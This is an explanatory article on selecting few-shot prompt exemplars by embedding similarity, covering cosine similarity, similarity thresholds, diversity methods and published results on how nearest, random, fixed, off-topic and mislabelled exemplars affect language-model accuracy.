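# Choosing few-shot examples by embedding similarity: thresholds, verified examples and the risk of misleading the model

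## What does it mean to choose a prompt's examples by similarity?

A large language model extends a passage one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every token that could come next. In few-shot prompting, a common way to give such a model a task, the user puts a few solved cases in the prompt, followed by a new case without its answer, and the model's continuation supplies the answer. A system may have thousands of solved cases but room in the prompt for only five. Many systems choose the stored cases whose text is most similar to the new one.

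An exemplar is a solved case in the prompt, which many papers call a "demonstration" or "shot". It pairs an input with its output, sometimes with the reasoning that connects them. The query is the new input, and the exemplar pool is the stored collection of solved cases. In agents, which are programs in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, the pool is often called memory.

### In-context learning

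A short prompt with two exemplars and a query looks like this:

```
Give the opposite of each word.

Word: sunny
Opposite: gloomy

Word: windy
Opposite: calm

Word: rainy
Opposite:
```

A fitting continuation would be "dry". The examples show both the task and the expected format, which is a single lowercase word with no explanation. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for users of its Claude models, describes examples as one of the most reliable ways to steer format, tone and structure.

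The model itself stays as it was. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and a prompt leaves them alone. What changes is the text on which each prediction depends. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, write the probability of an answer y, made up of T tokens, as

p(y | C, x) = ∏ p(yₜ | C, x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), with the product running over t = 1, …, T

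where x is the query and C is the exemplars joined into one string. Different exemplars mean a different C, and so different probabilities from the same weights.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, called this in-context learning. It compared prompts with no exemplars (zero-shot), one (one-shot) and several (few-shot). In one test the model had to recover a word from a string with stray symbols between its letters, such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". GPT-3 got 8 percent right from an instruction alone, 45 percent with one exemplar and 67 percent with a hundred. But a single exemplar can also lower accuracy. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model supplies the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76.2 percent with no exemplars, 72.5 with one and 86.4 with many. The comparison is a little uneven because the zero-shot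 prompt had a different format. The researchers guessed that the model needs several exemplars to pick up the pattern. They left open whether a model learns a new task from its exemplars or only recognises one from its training.

### From random draws to retrieval

Brown and colleagues, the GPT-3 researchers, chose examples without regard to the query. They drew them at random from the task's training set, typically 10 to 100 at a time because the model could take in only 2,048 tokens. On SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language-understanding tasks, they drew 32 new examples for every problem in six of the tasks and used a single random set for each of the other two. *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models*, a survey by Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), is therefore not quite right in describing early work of this kind as using one fixed set per task, though other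 researchers did write fixed sets by hand.

Choosing a prompt's examples at random gave erratic results. When Liu and colleagues ran GPT-3 on one sentiment test with five random sets of examples, accuracy ranged from 86.9 to 95.8 percent. They instead chose the training examples nearest to each query, which beat random choice in most of their tests.

This kind of selection is now available in off-the-shelf tools. LangChain's *How to select examples by similarity*, a guide to an open-source programming library, shows how to do it in a few lines of code. In its pool of five antonym pairs, the query "rainy" retrieves sunny/gloomy and "large" retrieves tall/short. Google Cloud's *Example Store overview* describes a hosted service that stores examples and retrieves them as requests come in.

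### The steps, from pool to prompt

A recent study shows the procedure at small scale. Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2*, had a small language model pull events, hazards and causal links out of US aviation accident reports. One of their set-ups retrieved exemplars for each report. With a threshold added, which their study did not use, the steps are these:

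1. Build the pool. Nanyonga and colleagues annotated 12 accident reports by hand. More often the pool is the labelled training data for a task. Luo and colleagues also list pools that mix several tasks, pools borrowed from a related task or language, and pools of answers that a model generated itself. Agents add to theirs as they work.
2. Embed the input of every exemplar. An encoder, a model separate from the one that will answer, turns each text into a vector called an embedding, so that texts with related content tend to lie close together. The aviation study's encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, produces 384 numbers per text. The system can do this once, in advance.
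3. Embed the query with the same encoder when it arrives.
4. Compute the similarity between the query's embedding and each stored one, and rank the exemplars from most to least similar.
5. Keep at most k exemplars (four, in the aviation study), and drop any whose similarity falls below the threshold.
6. Put the survivors in order and write the prompt: instruction, exemplars with their outputs, query. If there are no survivors, send the query with the instruction alone. This is the zero-shot fallback.

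Step 2 requires choosing which text to embed. By default, LangChain's selector embeds all of an exemplar's fields together, including the output, even though the query has no output to match against. A setting restricts it to chosen fields. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) embeds only the question and keeps the worked reasoning for the prompt. Boilerplate in the embedded text can also inflate similarity. In *Evolve Together, Fall into Place* (2026), a study of agents that learn from stored experience, even unrelated problems from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, reached a similarity of 0.64 when the shared prompt template was included. That is well above the 0.38 cutoff the study used for GAIA with the template removed.

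The ordering in step 6 seems to matter little in some settings and a lot in others. Liu and colleagues put the most similar exemplar first by default and scored 41.6 percent on a set of factual questions. Putting it last, next to the query, scored 42.8 percent, and three random orders fell in between. On two other question sets, the default did slightly better. Chung and colleagues tested five random orders of the same exemplars. When the exemplars contained long reasoning, the spread in accuracy grew as they added more exemplars, whereas on classification tasks it stayed low.

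### Cosine similarity by hand

The usual measure in step 4 is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. For a query vector q and an exemplar vector e,

cos(q, e) = (q · e) / (‖q‖ ‖e‖)

The numerator is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries. The denominator is the product of their lengths, and a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result ranges from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (a right angle) to 1 (the same direction).

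Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the query's embedding is (3, 4), its length is √(9 + 16) = 5.

| Exemplar | Dot product with (3, 4) | Product of lengths | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (4, 3) | 12 + 12 = 24 | 5 × 5 = 25 | 0.96 |
| B = (1, 0) | 3 + 0 = 3 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 0.60 |
| C = (4, −3) | 12 − 12 = 0 | 5 × 5 = 25 | 0.00 |

Top-k retrieval with k = 2 selects A and B. Adding a similarity threshold of 0.7 leaves only A, even though there is room for a second example. Raising the threshold to 0.97 excludes both, so the model receives the query with no examples.

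Cosine similarity ignores the length of the embeddings. An exemplar at (6, 8) points the same way as the query, so its cosine is 1, even though it lies 5 units from the query and A lies only about 1.4 units away. Ranking by straight-line distance would put A first. If the system first scales every embedding to length 1, as Nanyonga and colleagues did, the cosine equals the dot product and both measures give the same ranking.

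### Which, how many, and whether any

The procedure involves three choices, and any of them can be wrong even if the others are right. The similarity measure determines how the examples are ranked, k limits how many go in the prompt, and the threshold determines whether any are similar enough to include.

Plain top-k retrieval never makes the last of these decisions. If the pool stays the same but the query changes to (−4, 3), the similarities become −0.28 for A, −0.8 for B and −1 for C. All three are negative, but top-2 retrieval still returns A and B because they score highest. In the aviation study, every accident report received four of the twelve exemplars, however little those four had in common with it.

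Liao, Shi and colleagues (2026) justify the threshold in *MemQ*, a memory system for agents, by assuming that a model can generalise from a past experience only within some distance of it, a "radius of competence". The threshold expresses that radius as a similarity. When no memory reaches it, the system treats the task as new and falls back to zero-shot prompting. *MemRL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier system by some of the same researchers, applies the same rule. Both systems apply the threshold before the top-k cut, and the order matters because they rank the remaining memories by a score that also reflects how useful each has been. Without the earlier filter, a memory that had been useful for a different kind of task could take one of the k places. If similarity alone determined the ranking, the order would make no difference, because the examples that pass the threshold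 would always be at the top of the list. The right cutoff is harder to choose, since a similarity of 0.6 can mean different things for different encoders and kinds of text.

A system can also choose the number of exemplars without using similarity scores. *One size doesn't fit all* (2024) trains a classifier to predict from the query how many exemplars it needs, from 0 (zero-shot) up to a maximum M. *In-Context Learning* (2024) presents the same method and bases its reasoning on web search. Some queries need only a few exemplars because good candidates appear near the top of the list, while others require the system to look further down. For easy queries, extra context may hurt performance. *DACE For Railway Acronym Disambiguation* (2025) uses a simpler rule. If the acronym in the query occurs in the training data, the system retrieves up to six exemplars by word overlap; otherwise, the model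 works zero-shot.

Top-k selection scores each exemplar separately, so even with a sensible threshold it may pick exemplars that are nearly identical. Luo and colleagues describe two common fixes. One groups the pool into k clusters and takes the exemplar nearest to the query from each. The other picks exemplars one at a time, taking into account those already chosen.

### Exemplars and documents

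Retrieval-augmented generation uses much of the same machinery to search a library for relevant documents and paste them into the prompt, so that the model can draw facts from them. An exemplar instead shows the model how to get from an input to an output, and its own content is often irrelevant to the answer. Nanyonga and colleagues state that their retrieved reports illustrate how to fill in the extraction form and that every fact in the answer has to come from the report under analysis, so a detail copied from an exemplar would be an error.

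With factual questions, a retrieved exemplar can supply information as well as demonstrate the task. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-3 which city had Zeus as its patron god. One of the retrieved exemplars was a question about the statue of Zeus at Olympia, and GPT-3 answered "Olympia", which matched the reference answer. With random exemplars it answered "Athens". The retrieved exemplar probably helped by mentioning Olympia rather than by demonstrating the task, so gains on question-answering tests can combine both effects.

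Similarity is a more reliable guide for finding facts than for choosing exemplars. Texts on the same subject are a good place to look for a fact, but an exemplar should be judged by its utility, which is the change in the chance of a correct answer when it is added to the prompt. Cosine similarity does not measure this, and two problems on the same subject can need different methods. Kweon, Kang and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* that an off-the-shelf encoder does not account for what the answering model has already learned, so a close match may add nothing. Zhang and colleagues describe the assumption behind standard retrieval as "similar implies useful", and they built MemRL because they doubt that it holds for agents.

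## Do the nearest examples work better than random or fixed ones?

The nearest examples usually work better, but the size of the gain depends on the baseline. A random baseline draws new examples from the pool for each query, while a fixed baseline gives every query the same set. The nearest examples have beaten random ones in most published tests since 2021, in one case by more than 40 points. Of two recent studies that used a fixed set, one found a small gain and the other found no clear gain. The result also depends on which text is embedded. On some tasks, examples with similar wording did worse than random ones.

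### The first experiment, with GPT-3

Liu and colleagues first tested GPT-3 on 100 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions. They gave it either the ten training questions closest to each one, with their answers, or the ten farthest. GPT-3 got 46 percent right with the closest and 31 percent with the farthest.

The main experiment compared the nearest examples with the same number of random ones on five tests. The encoders were three versions of RoBERTa-large, a language model that turns text into vectors. One had only general pretraining. Another was also trained on inference, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another. The last was trained both on inference and to rate how similar two sentences are in meaning.

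| Test | Exemplars | Random | Nearest, general encoder | Nearest, inference training | Nearest, inference and similarity training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (is a film review positive?) | 3 | 88.0 | 92.0 | 90.4 | 90.2 |
| ToTTo (describe table cells in a sentence) | 2 | 28.4 | 40.3 | 39.1 | 38.1 |
| Natural Questions | 64 | 28.6 | 40.0 | 40.8 | 41.6 |
| Web Questions | 64 | 41.0 | 47.7 | 50.6 | 50.2 |
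| TriviaQA | 10 | 59.2 | 57.5 | 60.9 | 62.4 |

The ToTTo scores are BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference text, and the others are percentages of correct answers. The nearest examples scored higher in 14 of the 15 comparisons, all except TriviaQA with the general encoder. Extra training of the encoder raised scores on factual questions but slightly lowered them on the other two tasks, so no single encoder was best on every task. On film reviews, a fourth version trained on sentiment labels did best, at 93.4 percent.

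Liu and colleagues tested whether GPT-3 was only copying the answers in its retrieved examples by taking a majority vote among those answers, without using GPT-3. With the general encoder, voting scored 50 percent on film reviews, no better than chance, and 24 percent on Natural Questions, so GPT-3 was clearly adding something. But most of the relevant knowledge was already in the sentiment-trained encoder, since voting alone scored 92.5 percent with it and GPT-3 improved on that by only about one point.

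Retrieved exemplars also showed GPT-3 what kind of answer to give. With random exemplars, it said the Dewey decimal system came from the Library of Congress. The retrieved exemplars included questions about where the name "Jack Russell" and the formula for the area of a circle came from, each with a person as the answer, and with these GPT-3 answered "Melvil Dewey". On ToTTo, GPT-3 reported a basketball player's points, rebounds and assists when given retrieved exemplars, as the reference sentence did. With random ones, it gave only the points and made up a senior year at the University of Texas.

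### Retrievers trained on the model's probabilities

Rubin, Herzig and Berant (2021), in *Learning To Retrieve Prompts for In-Context Learning*, trained a retriever to rank exemplars by how likely they make the correct answer. Their tasks turn ordinary sentences into formal notation, such as "call Zoey's wife" into a nested command for a phone assistant. The training works as follows:

1. Take a solved case with input x and output y. Use keyword search to find 50 other solved cases whose outputs resemble y.
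2. Put each candidate e in a prompt by itself and compute s(e) = P(y | e, x), the probability that a language model gives to the correct output.
3. Label the five candidates with the highest scores as positive and the five with the lowest as negative.
4. Train two encoders, one for queries and one for exemplars, so that the dot product is high for positive pairs and low for the others.

After training, selection needs only a vector search, with no calls to the language model.

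The score in step 2 gives the same ranking as utility, P(y | e, x) − P(y | x), because P(y | x) is the same for every candidate. But the labels in step 3 are relative, so the top five count as positive even if all 50 candidates make the correct output less likely than using no exemplar would. A retriever trained this way learns to rank exemplars but gets no training signal about when to use none.

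The main test used GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, both to score candidates and to answer. The figures are percentages of correct outputs on three datasets.

| Selection method | BREAK | MTOP | SMCalFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.7 | 7.3 | 8.9 |
| Nearest by embedding | 21.6 | 48.7 | 43.6 |
| Keyword match (BM25) | 26.0 | 52.9 | 46.1 |
| Trained retriever | 31.9 | 64.2 | 54.3 |
| Best s(e), using the correct output | 43.1 | 71.6 | 73.7 |

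BM25 is a standard search formula that scores texts by the words they share, giving more weight to rare words. It beat the embeddings on all three datasets. A retriever that Rubin and colleagues trained to imitate BM25 did slightly worse than BM25 itself, so the further gain came from the language model's signal rather than from training alone. The method in the last row needs the correct output in advance, so no real system could use it, but its score shows that selection had a lot of room to improve.

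A later method, from *Linear-Time Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning via Gradient Estimation* (2025), estimates an exemplar's effect without training a retriever. It uses gradients, which measure how a model's output responds to small changes. With DeepSeek-7B, ten exemplars chosen this way did as well as the 150 nearest.

### What the embedding leaves out

Choosing examples by subject matter can work poorly in relation extraction, where the model must name the relation between two given entities in a sentence or reply that there is none. Two sentences about the same company can express different relations.

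*GPT-RE* (Wan, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) tested three ways of embedding the sentences, with a later version of GPT-3 as the answering model. The first embedded the whole sentence. The second put a phrase naming the two entities before the sentence, such as "He" and "Lisa" for "He has a sister Lisa". The third used the internal vectors for the entity pair from PURE, a relation classifier trained on the labelled data. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the true relations that it finds.

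| Selection method | SemEval | TACRED | SciERC | ACE05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, with balanced labels | 70.0 | 32.5 | 17.9 | 9.0 |
| Nearest whole sentence | 79.9 | 33.5 | 21.0 | 6.3 |
| Nearest sentence with entities named | 81.0 | 37.4 | 26.5 | 8.7 |
| Nearest by trained relation vector | 91.9 | 72.1 | 69.0 | 68.7 |

On ACE05, choosing examples by whole-sentence similarity did worse than choosing them at random. Adding the entity names improved results on every dataset, but not enough to beat random choice on ACE05.

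Much of the jump in the last row probably comes from what the PURE classifier has learned, which reaches GPT-3 through the exemplars' labels, rather than from better retrieval. PURE by itself scores 89.9, 69.7, 68.5 and 70.1 on the four datasets. GPT-3 with the retrieved exemplars scored between 0.6 and 2.4 points higher on three of them and lower on ACE05. Anyone with enough labelled data to train such a retriever could also just use the classifier.

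*Skill-Based Few-Shot Selection for In-Context Learning* (An, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that needs no such training. The main task in the paper is to turn a question into SQL, the database query language. The researchers embedded a description of the skill each question requires instead of the question itself. For a question about how many colleges a football team's players came from, the description says to join two tables and count the distinct values in a column. They wrote 16 descriptions by hand, and a language model wrote the rest, including one for each new question.

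On Spider, a standard SQL test, GPT-4 got 76.1 percent right with random exemplars, 76.7 percent with the nearest questions and 81.3 percent with the nearest skill descriptions. Both retrieval conditions used the same encoder, so the difference between them came from the text it encoded. With a weaker model, code-cushman-002, the nearest questions did worse than random exemplars, scoring 67.6 percent compared with 72.2, while skill descriptions scored 74.5. Using skill descriptions requires an extra model call for every query.

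### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Kweon and colleagues ran the broadest recent comparison. They gave eight examples to six open models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on six tests ranging from common-sense questions to medicine and law. Across the 36 combinations of model and test, the nearest examples beat random ones by an average of 6.3 points and did worse in only one combination, by 0.3 points. Embeddings also beat BM25 in 35 of the 36, the reverse of what Rubin and colleagues had found. The difference in tasks may explain this reversal just as well as better encoders do, because words from the input often reappear in the output when the task is to turn a sentence into notation.

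The same researchers tested three commercial models with five examples each. The nearest examples beat random ones in all nine comparisons, by between 0.9 and 7.3 points. On medical exam questions, GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 64.2 percent with random examples to 70.3 percent with the nearest ones. The models are now about two years old, and none was the strongest of its time.

Honda, Murakami and Zhang (2025), in *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet*, tested a stronger model, GPT-4.1, on eight reasoning tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. In each of three runs, their fixed baseline used the same eight randomly drawn exemplars for every query. They compared it with retrieval, with a prompt containing the whole pool of 100 or 150 exemplars, and with a "cheat sheet", a summary of the pool that GPT-4.1 wrote once per task.

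| Prompt | Average accuracy | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Eight fixed exemplars | 87.1 | 2,334 |
| Eight by BM25 | 86.9 | 2,024 |
| Eight nearest by cosine similarity | 89.1 | 2,294 |
| Cheat sheet and two exemplars | 90.0 | 2,036 |
| The whole pool | 91.0 | 42,461 |

Choosing the nearest eight exemplars recovered about half of the gain from showing the whole pool, at about a twentieth of the length. But a two-point difference is only about 16 of the 787 test questions. Honda and colleagues also picked these eight tasks because extra exemplars helped on them. On the mathematics and science tests they tried, going from eight exemplars to hundreds brought no real improvement, so the choice of exemplars may matter less there.

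The aviation study is a cleaner test of retrieval against a fixed set because only the choice of the four exemplars in the prompt changed. Nanyonga and colleagues tested SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters, on 300 accident reports. The model had to extract concepts such as hazards, identify the causal relations between them, quote its evidence and follow a set format.

| Measure | Four fixed | Four retrieved | Difference (95% interval) |
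|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts (F1) | 31.52 | 32.27 | +0.75 (−0.92 to 2.40) |
| Relations (F1) | 5.12 | 4.47 | −0.65 (−3.39 to 2.12) |
| Quotations that match the report exactly (%) | 54.02 | 59.45 | +5.42 (1.89 to 8.85) |
| Outputs in the required format (%) | 42.67 | 33.33 | −9.33 (−17.00 to −1.33) |

The intervals for both concepts and relations include zero, so retrieval had no clear advantage in accuracy. It made exact quotation more common but correct formatting less common. The prompts did differ, since only about one of the four retrieved exemplars was also in the fixed set, judging by how often each exemplar appeared.

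The effect of retrieval varied widely by category, which the average does not show. With retrieval, F1 for environmental factors rose from 0.5 to 12.6, while F1 for human factors fell from 16.0 to 5.4. The retrieved exemplars contained about twice as many environmental factors as the fixed ones and about half as many human factors. The model seems to have found more of whatever its exemplars illustrated, but Nanyonga and colleagues did not vary the mix of categories separately, so they do not claim it as the cause. They also ran a stronger model, Qwen3-8B, on 35 of the reports. It scored 49.9 on concepts with the four fixed exemplars and 48.6 with the four retrieved ones, but 35 reports are too few to establish which works better.

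Retrieval also beat random choice in two other studies. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) used a Mistral model to detect illicit promotion. Both BM25 and embeddings beat random selection at almost every number of examples, and embeddings did as well as BM25 or slightly better. *On Theoretical Interpretations of Concept-Based In-Context Learning* (2025) ranked examples by its own similarity measure. The top five beat five random ones from the same task, even with the larger Qwen3-32B.

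### When the nearest exemplars repeat each other

Top-k retrieval can fill a prompt with near-duplicates. In the earlier worked example, the query at (3, 4) and exemplar A at (4, 3) have a similarity of 0.96. Suppose the pool also holds an exact copy of A and an exemplar D at (0, 1), whose similarity to the query is 0.80. Top-2 retrieval leaves out D and returns A and its copy, which adds nothing.

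Maximal marginal relevance, a method from document search, avoids this by subtracting a penalty for overlap with the exemplars already chosen:

score(e) = λ · cos(q, e) − (1 − λ) · (highest cosine between e and any chosen exemplar)

The weight λ sets the balance between relevance and variety. With λ = 0.5 and A already in the prompt, the copy scores 0.5 × 0.96 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.02. D has a similarity of 0.60 to A, so it scores 0.5 × 0.80 − 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.10 and becomes the second example.

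An and colleagues compared this method with plain nearest-exemplar retrieval, using the same encoder for both. Across four older OpenAI models and eight tests, it did better in 29 of 32 comparisons. Most gains were modest, but on one part of COGS, a sentence-parsing test, they were about 15 to 18 points.

Other methods score a whole set of examples together. A determinantal point process gives a high score to sets of relevant examples that differ from one another. For two equally relevant examples with similarity s, the score is proportional to 1 − s², which is zero for exact copies. When Kweon and colleagues added this scoring to nearest-example retrieval on three Llama models, accuracy rose in all 18 comparisons, by 0.8 points on average.

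Their own method, TopicK, looks at which topics the exemplars cover. A small network predicts how strongly each query and each exemplar involves each topic. The system also estimates how well the answering model knows a topic from its zero-shot accuracy on pool questions about it. The relevance of an exemplar d to a query x is then

r(x, d) = Σₜ (need for topic t in x) × (coverage of t by d) / (model's knowledge of t)

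plus a weighted cosine similarity. After each pick, only topics that the prompt does not yet cover count towards the next one.

In one example, the query is about the name for organisms that mainly eat plants. The network scores the need for "omnivore" at 0.90 and for "herbivore" at 0.87, but the model's knowledge score is lower for herbivores (0.75, against 0.85). Dividing need by knowledge gives 1.06 for omnivores and 1.16 for herbivores, so herbivores get priority. The first exemplar is about carnivores, and the second is about what herbivores eat. Including both in the prompt makes the correct answer much more probable under the model. But the second exemplar nearly states the answer, so here too some of the benefit comes from supplying a fact.

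TopicK beat plain nearest-exemplar retrieval in all 36 of the same combinations, by 2.6 points on average. Only part of this gain comes from avoiding repetition. When Kweon and colleagues removed the rule about topics already covered, accuracy on three tests fell by 1.0 to 1.8 points. Removing the estimate of the model's knowledge lowered it about as much. They also report that TopicK's exemplars overlap least in topic, but this is weaker evidence because the method selects for low topic overlap.

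These gains may not carry over to stronger models. Set-BSR, which chooses examples that together cover the words of the query, beat plain retrieval by 1.7 points on average in tests by Kweon and colleagues. With GPT-4.1, Honda and colleagues measured 89.0 percent for Set-BSR and 89.1 percent for plain cosine similarity.

### When the gap opens and when it closes

Retrieval needs a pool that contains close matches. Liu and colleagues varied the pool for Natural Questions from 1,000 to 70,000 solved questions. Accuracy with the nearest examples rose as the pool grew, while accuracy with random examples hardly changed. The aviation study's pool held only 12 reports, so even the four nearest may not have been close matches, and its result is weak evidence of how well retrieval could work with thousands of annotated reports.

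The gap between nearest and random examples is widest when a close match contains parts of the answer. In the phone-assistant data, a similar request often needs the same command names in the same arrangement, and a model that has never seen the notation can hardly guess them. Random examples seldom include the right names, which probably explains the 7 percent score. In Spider, the training and test questions have no databases in common, so a question with similar wording offers little to copy. Using the nearest questions instead of random ones raised GPT-4's score by only 0.6 points.

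Retrieved exemplars can also carry local information that a fixed set lacks. *Query Suggestion for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Dynamic In-Context Learning* (2026) had a model suggest questions that a particular search system could answer. Static exemplars produced suggestions that were close to the user's question but often unanswerable. Retrieved exemplars, which included both successes and failures, led to more answerable suggestions on every dataset.

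Nearest exemplars also have less of an advantage over random ones when the model already scores high with random ones. On SciQ, a science quiz, nearest exemplars raised Qwen2.5-0.5B from 71.0 to 78.3 percent, but Qwen2.5-7B only from 94.6 to 95.1. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the larger model gained more than the smaller one, 23.5 points compared with 3.0. It had scored only 50 percent on that test with random exemplars, so it had far more room to improve than on SciQ.

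Some models do best with no exemplars. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), the best number of exemplars ranged from zero to eight across five models. Better selection may not help a model that gets worse with more exemplars. *FEWMMBENCH* (Dogan, Kesen and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 open models that read both images and text, with up to 9 billion parameters, and found almost no difference in performance between similar and random exemplars. The versions trained to follow instructions already did well without exemplars, and adding either kind barely improved them.

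## What happens when the examples are off topic?

Off-topic examples usually do worse than good ones, but they often still beat having no examples. Examples do the clearest damage when the output does not belong to its input, mainly in tasks where the model writes free text, such as translation. Much of the evidence predates 2025, and the newer experiments mostly used small models or models from 2023 and 2024.

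### Four meanings of "irrelevant"

Researchers use "irrelevant" for at least four different things. Suppose a system has to label film reviews as positive or negative.

| Kind of irrelevance | An exemplar of this kind |
|---|---|
| Another task | An English sentence with its French translation |
| Another subject within the task | A review of a vacuum cleaner, correctly labelled |
| Mismatched input and output | A glowing film review with the label "negative" |
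| Irrelevant text inside the exemplar | A correctly labelled film review, half of it about parking at the cinema |

An example with the wrong label can still be exactly on topic. If the system embeds only the inputs, the label doesn't affect the similarity score, so no similarity threshold will detect the error.

A similarity threshold removes examples, so it helps only if a poor example is worse than none. Many experiments compare poor examples with good ones instead. In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Task-Agnostic Prefix Prompt for Instruction Following*, Ye, Hwang and colleagues (2024) made both comparisons with GPT-3 on 12 tasks. The model scored 29.7 on average with no examples, 44.2 with examples from other tasks and 56.7 with examples from the right task. A system with only off-task examples in its pool would therefore have scored lower if it had filtered them out.

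### Wrong labels in classification

The best-known study of mismatched examples found surprisingly little harm. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave language models 16 examples with random labels. They tested six models, from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, though they ran the two largest models on only six of the datasets.

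Replacing correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Even examples whose labels were all wrong gave better results than no examples (zero-shot). With all labels wrong, MetaICL, a small model specially trained to learn from examples, kept 92 percent of its gain over zero-shot in classification and all of it in multiple choice. GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10 points in classification but still scored above zero-shot.

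Min and colleagues concluded that these models hardly use the pairing of inputs with labels. The models already associate praise with the word "positive" from their training. The exemplars show them the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the layout. Replacing the real labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the input in the usual way. Exemplars without labels did about as badly as no exemplars, or worse.

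Some results differ from the averages. Random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points on a set of financial news sentences. The researchers also mention later work in which reversing the labels, instead of randomising them, substantially lowered accuracy.

In one variant, they replaced every exemplar's input with the query itself and attached random labels. These exemplars did significantly worse than most other kinds even though the inputs were as similar to the query as possible, which complicates the case for selecting by similarity. They think the likely reason is that the repeated text no longer looked like a series of separate cases.

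### Mismatched translations

Poorly chosen examples do far more harm in translation. *In-context Examples Selection for Machine Translation* (Agrawal, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) tested XGLM, a multilingual model with 7.5 billion parameters, on translating German into English, first with different single examples and then with the best and worst combined. The scores are in BLEU, which measures word overlap.

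| Exemplars in the prompt | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Best | 32.14 |
| Worst | 1.12 |
| Best, then worst | 25.54 |
| Worst, then best | 31.43 |

Using only the worst example ruined the output. Adding a good example restored most of the lost quality, especially when it came last, next to the query.

The comparison is with a good exemplar, and there was no run without exemplars. Such a run would have meant little, because the exemplar was the model's only evidence that the task was translation. The prompt had no instruction, only a German sentence, an equals sign and an English sentence, followed by the new German sentence and another equals sign.

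Agrawal and colleagues call the bad exemplar both "noisy" and "unrelated", which mixes two kinds of irrelevance. Their other measurements suggest that the main problem is a mismatch between the source text and its translation. In the best German–English exemplars, 93 percent of the words had a counterpart in the other language, compared with 84 percent in random ones. For Russian–English, the figures were 89 and 66 percent.

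Very bad exemplars seem to be a minority, though not a negligible one. When the researchers scored 1,000 random exemplars one at a time, the mean was 29.95 BLEU, the best was 36.29 and the standard deviation was 9.55. Since the best score was only about 6 points above the mean, a standard deviation that large must come from a tail of very low scores. Someone who tests only a handful of random exemplars could easily miss these low scores.

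*Multilingual Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2023) reports a similar collapse. The model failed completely when the examples paired sentences with the wrong translations, and it also failed when they translated in the opposite direction to the task.

Newer models receive an explicit instruction, which ought to make them less dependent on the exemplars. Raith (2025) tested this in *Towards a Better Understanding of In-Context Learning in Large Language Models*, a bachelor's thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Each prompt contained an instruction to translate from one named language into another, followed by two, four or eight exemplars. In the mismatched condition, the German for "Alex caught his ball" might be paired with the English sentence "Noah found a coin".

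With mismatched exemplars, Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters, scored lower on every language pair than it did with no exemplars, and its scores fell further as more were added. Tower, a 7-billion-parameter model with extra training in translation, also scored lower than it did with no exemplars, but its scores fell more slowly. The fluent English in the exemplars did not help either model.

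In another condition, Raith replaced the example translations with Spanish ones, whatever the requested language. Llama began to answer in Spanish even when the instruction asked for English. Tower's translations into English hardly changed, but it started producing Spanish when the target was Czech, Ukrainian or Nepali, which were outside its translation training. Getting only the language name wrong, with "French" in front of a correct German translation, made almost no difference, so the models followed the language of the example translations rather than their labels.

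Mismatched examples probably do less harm in classification because the model chooses from a few labels it already understands, and a wrong pairing still shows it the right list. A mismatched translation shows the model that the task is to write an unrelated sentence. Ye and colleagues found the same split within one model, GPT-3, using examples that paired random input text with outputs from the right task. GPT-3 did better on classification with these than with a fixed set of examples from other tasks, but on free-text tasks it scored less than half as much as it did with the fixed set.

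Mismatched reasoning in the examples may also hurt performance. Min and colleagues cite experiments in which attaching the reasoning from a different problem significantly lowered performance, while wrong equations lowered it less than expected.

### The right task but another subject

An exemplar can be a good solution on a subject unrelated to the query. Min and colleagues came close to testing this by taking the exemplars' inputs from a collection of web news. A prompt for classifying financial sentiment might then contain a seller's description of a colour lithograph, labelled "neutral".

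The foreign text lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups compared with inputs from the right dataset. Both conditions used random labels, so the difference came from the inputs. The drop was larger than the one random labels caused on their own. MetaICL still kept 95 percent of its gain over zero-shot (with no exemplars) in classification and 82 percent in multiple choice, but GPT-J did significantly worse than zero-shot on multiple-choice questions.

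In translation, a change of subject did much less harm than a mismatch. Agrawal and colleagues translated texts from medicine, law, information technology and the Koran, using good exemplars from either the same field or a general collection made up largely of news. Translations made with the general exemplars scored 1.4 BLEU lower on average with one exemplar and 2.7 lower with 16.

Retrieval helped much more on texts with repeated wording. On legal texts, 16 good exemplars from the field scored 33.7 BLEU, while 16 retrieved by word overlap scored 59.6. On the Koran, the scores were 15.3 and 17.5. Unrelated exemplars were worse here mainly because they gave the model less wording to reuse.

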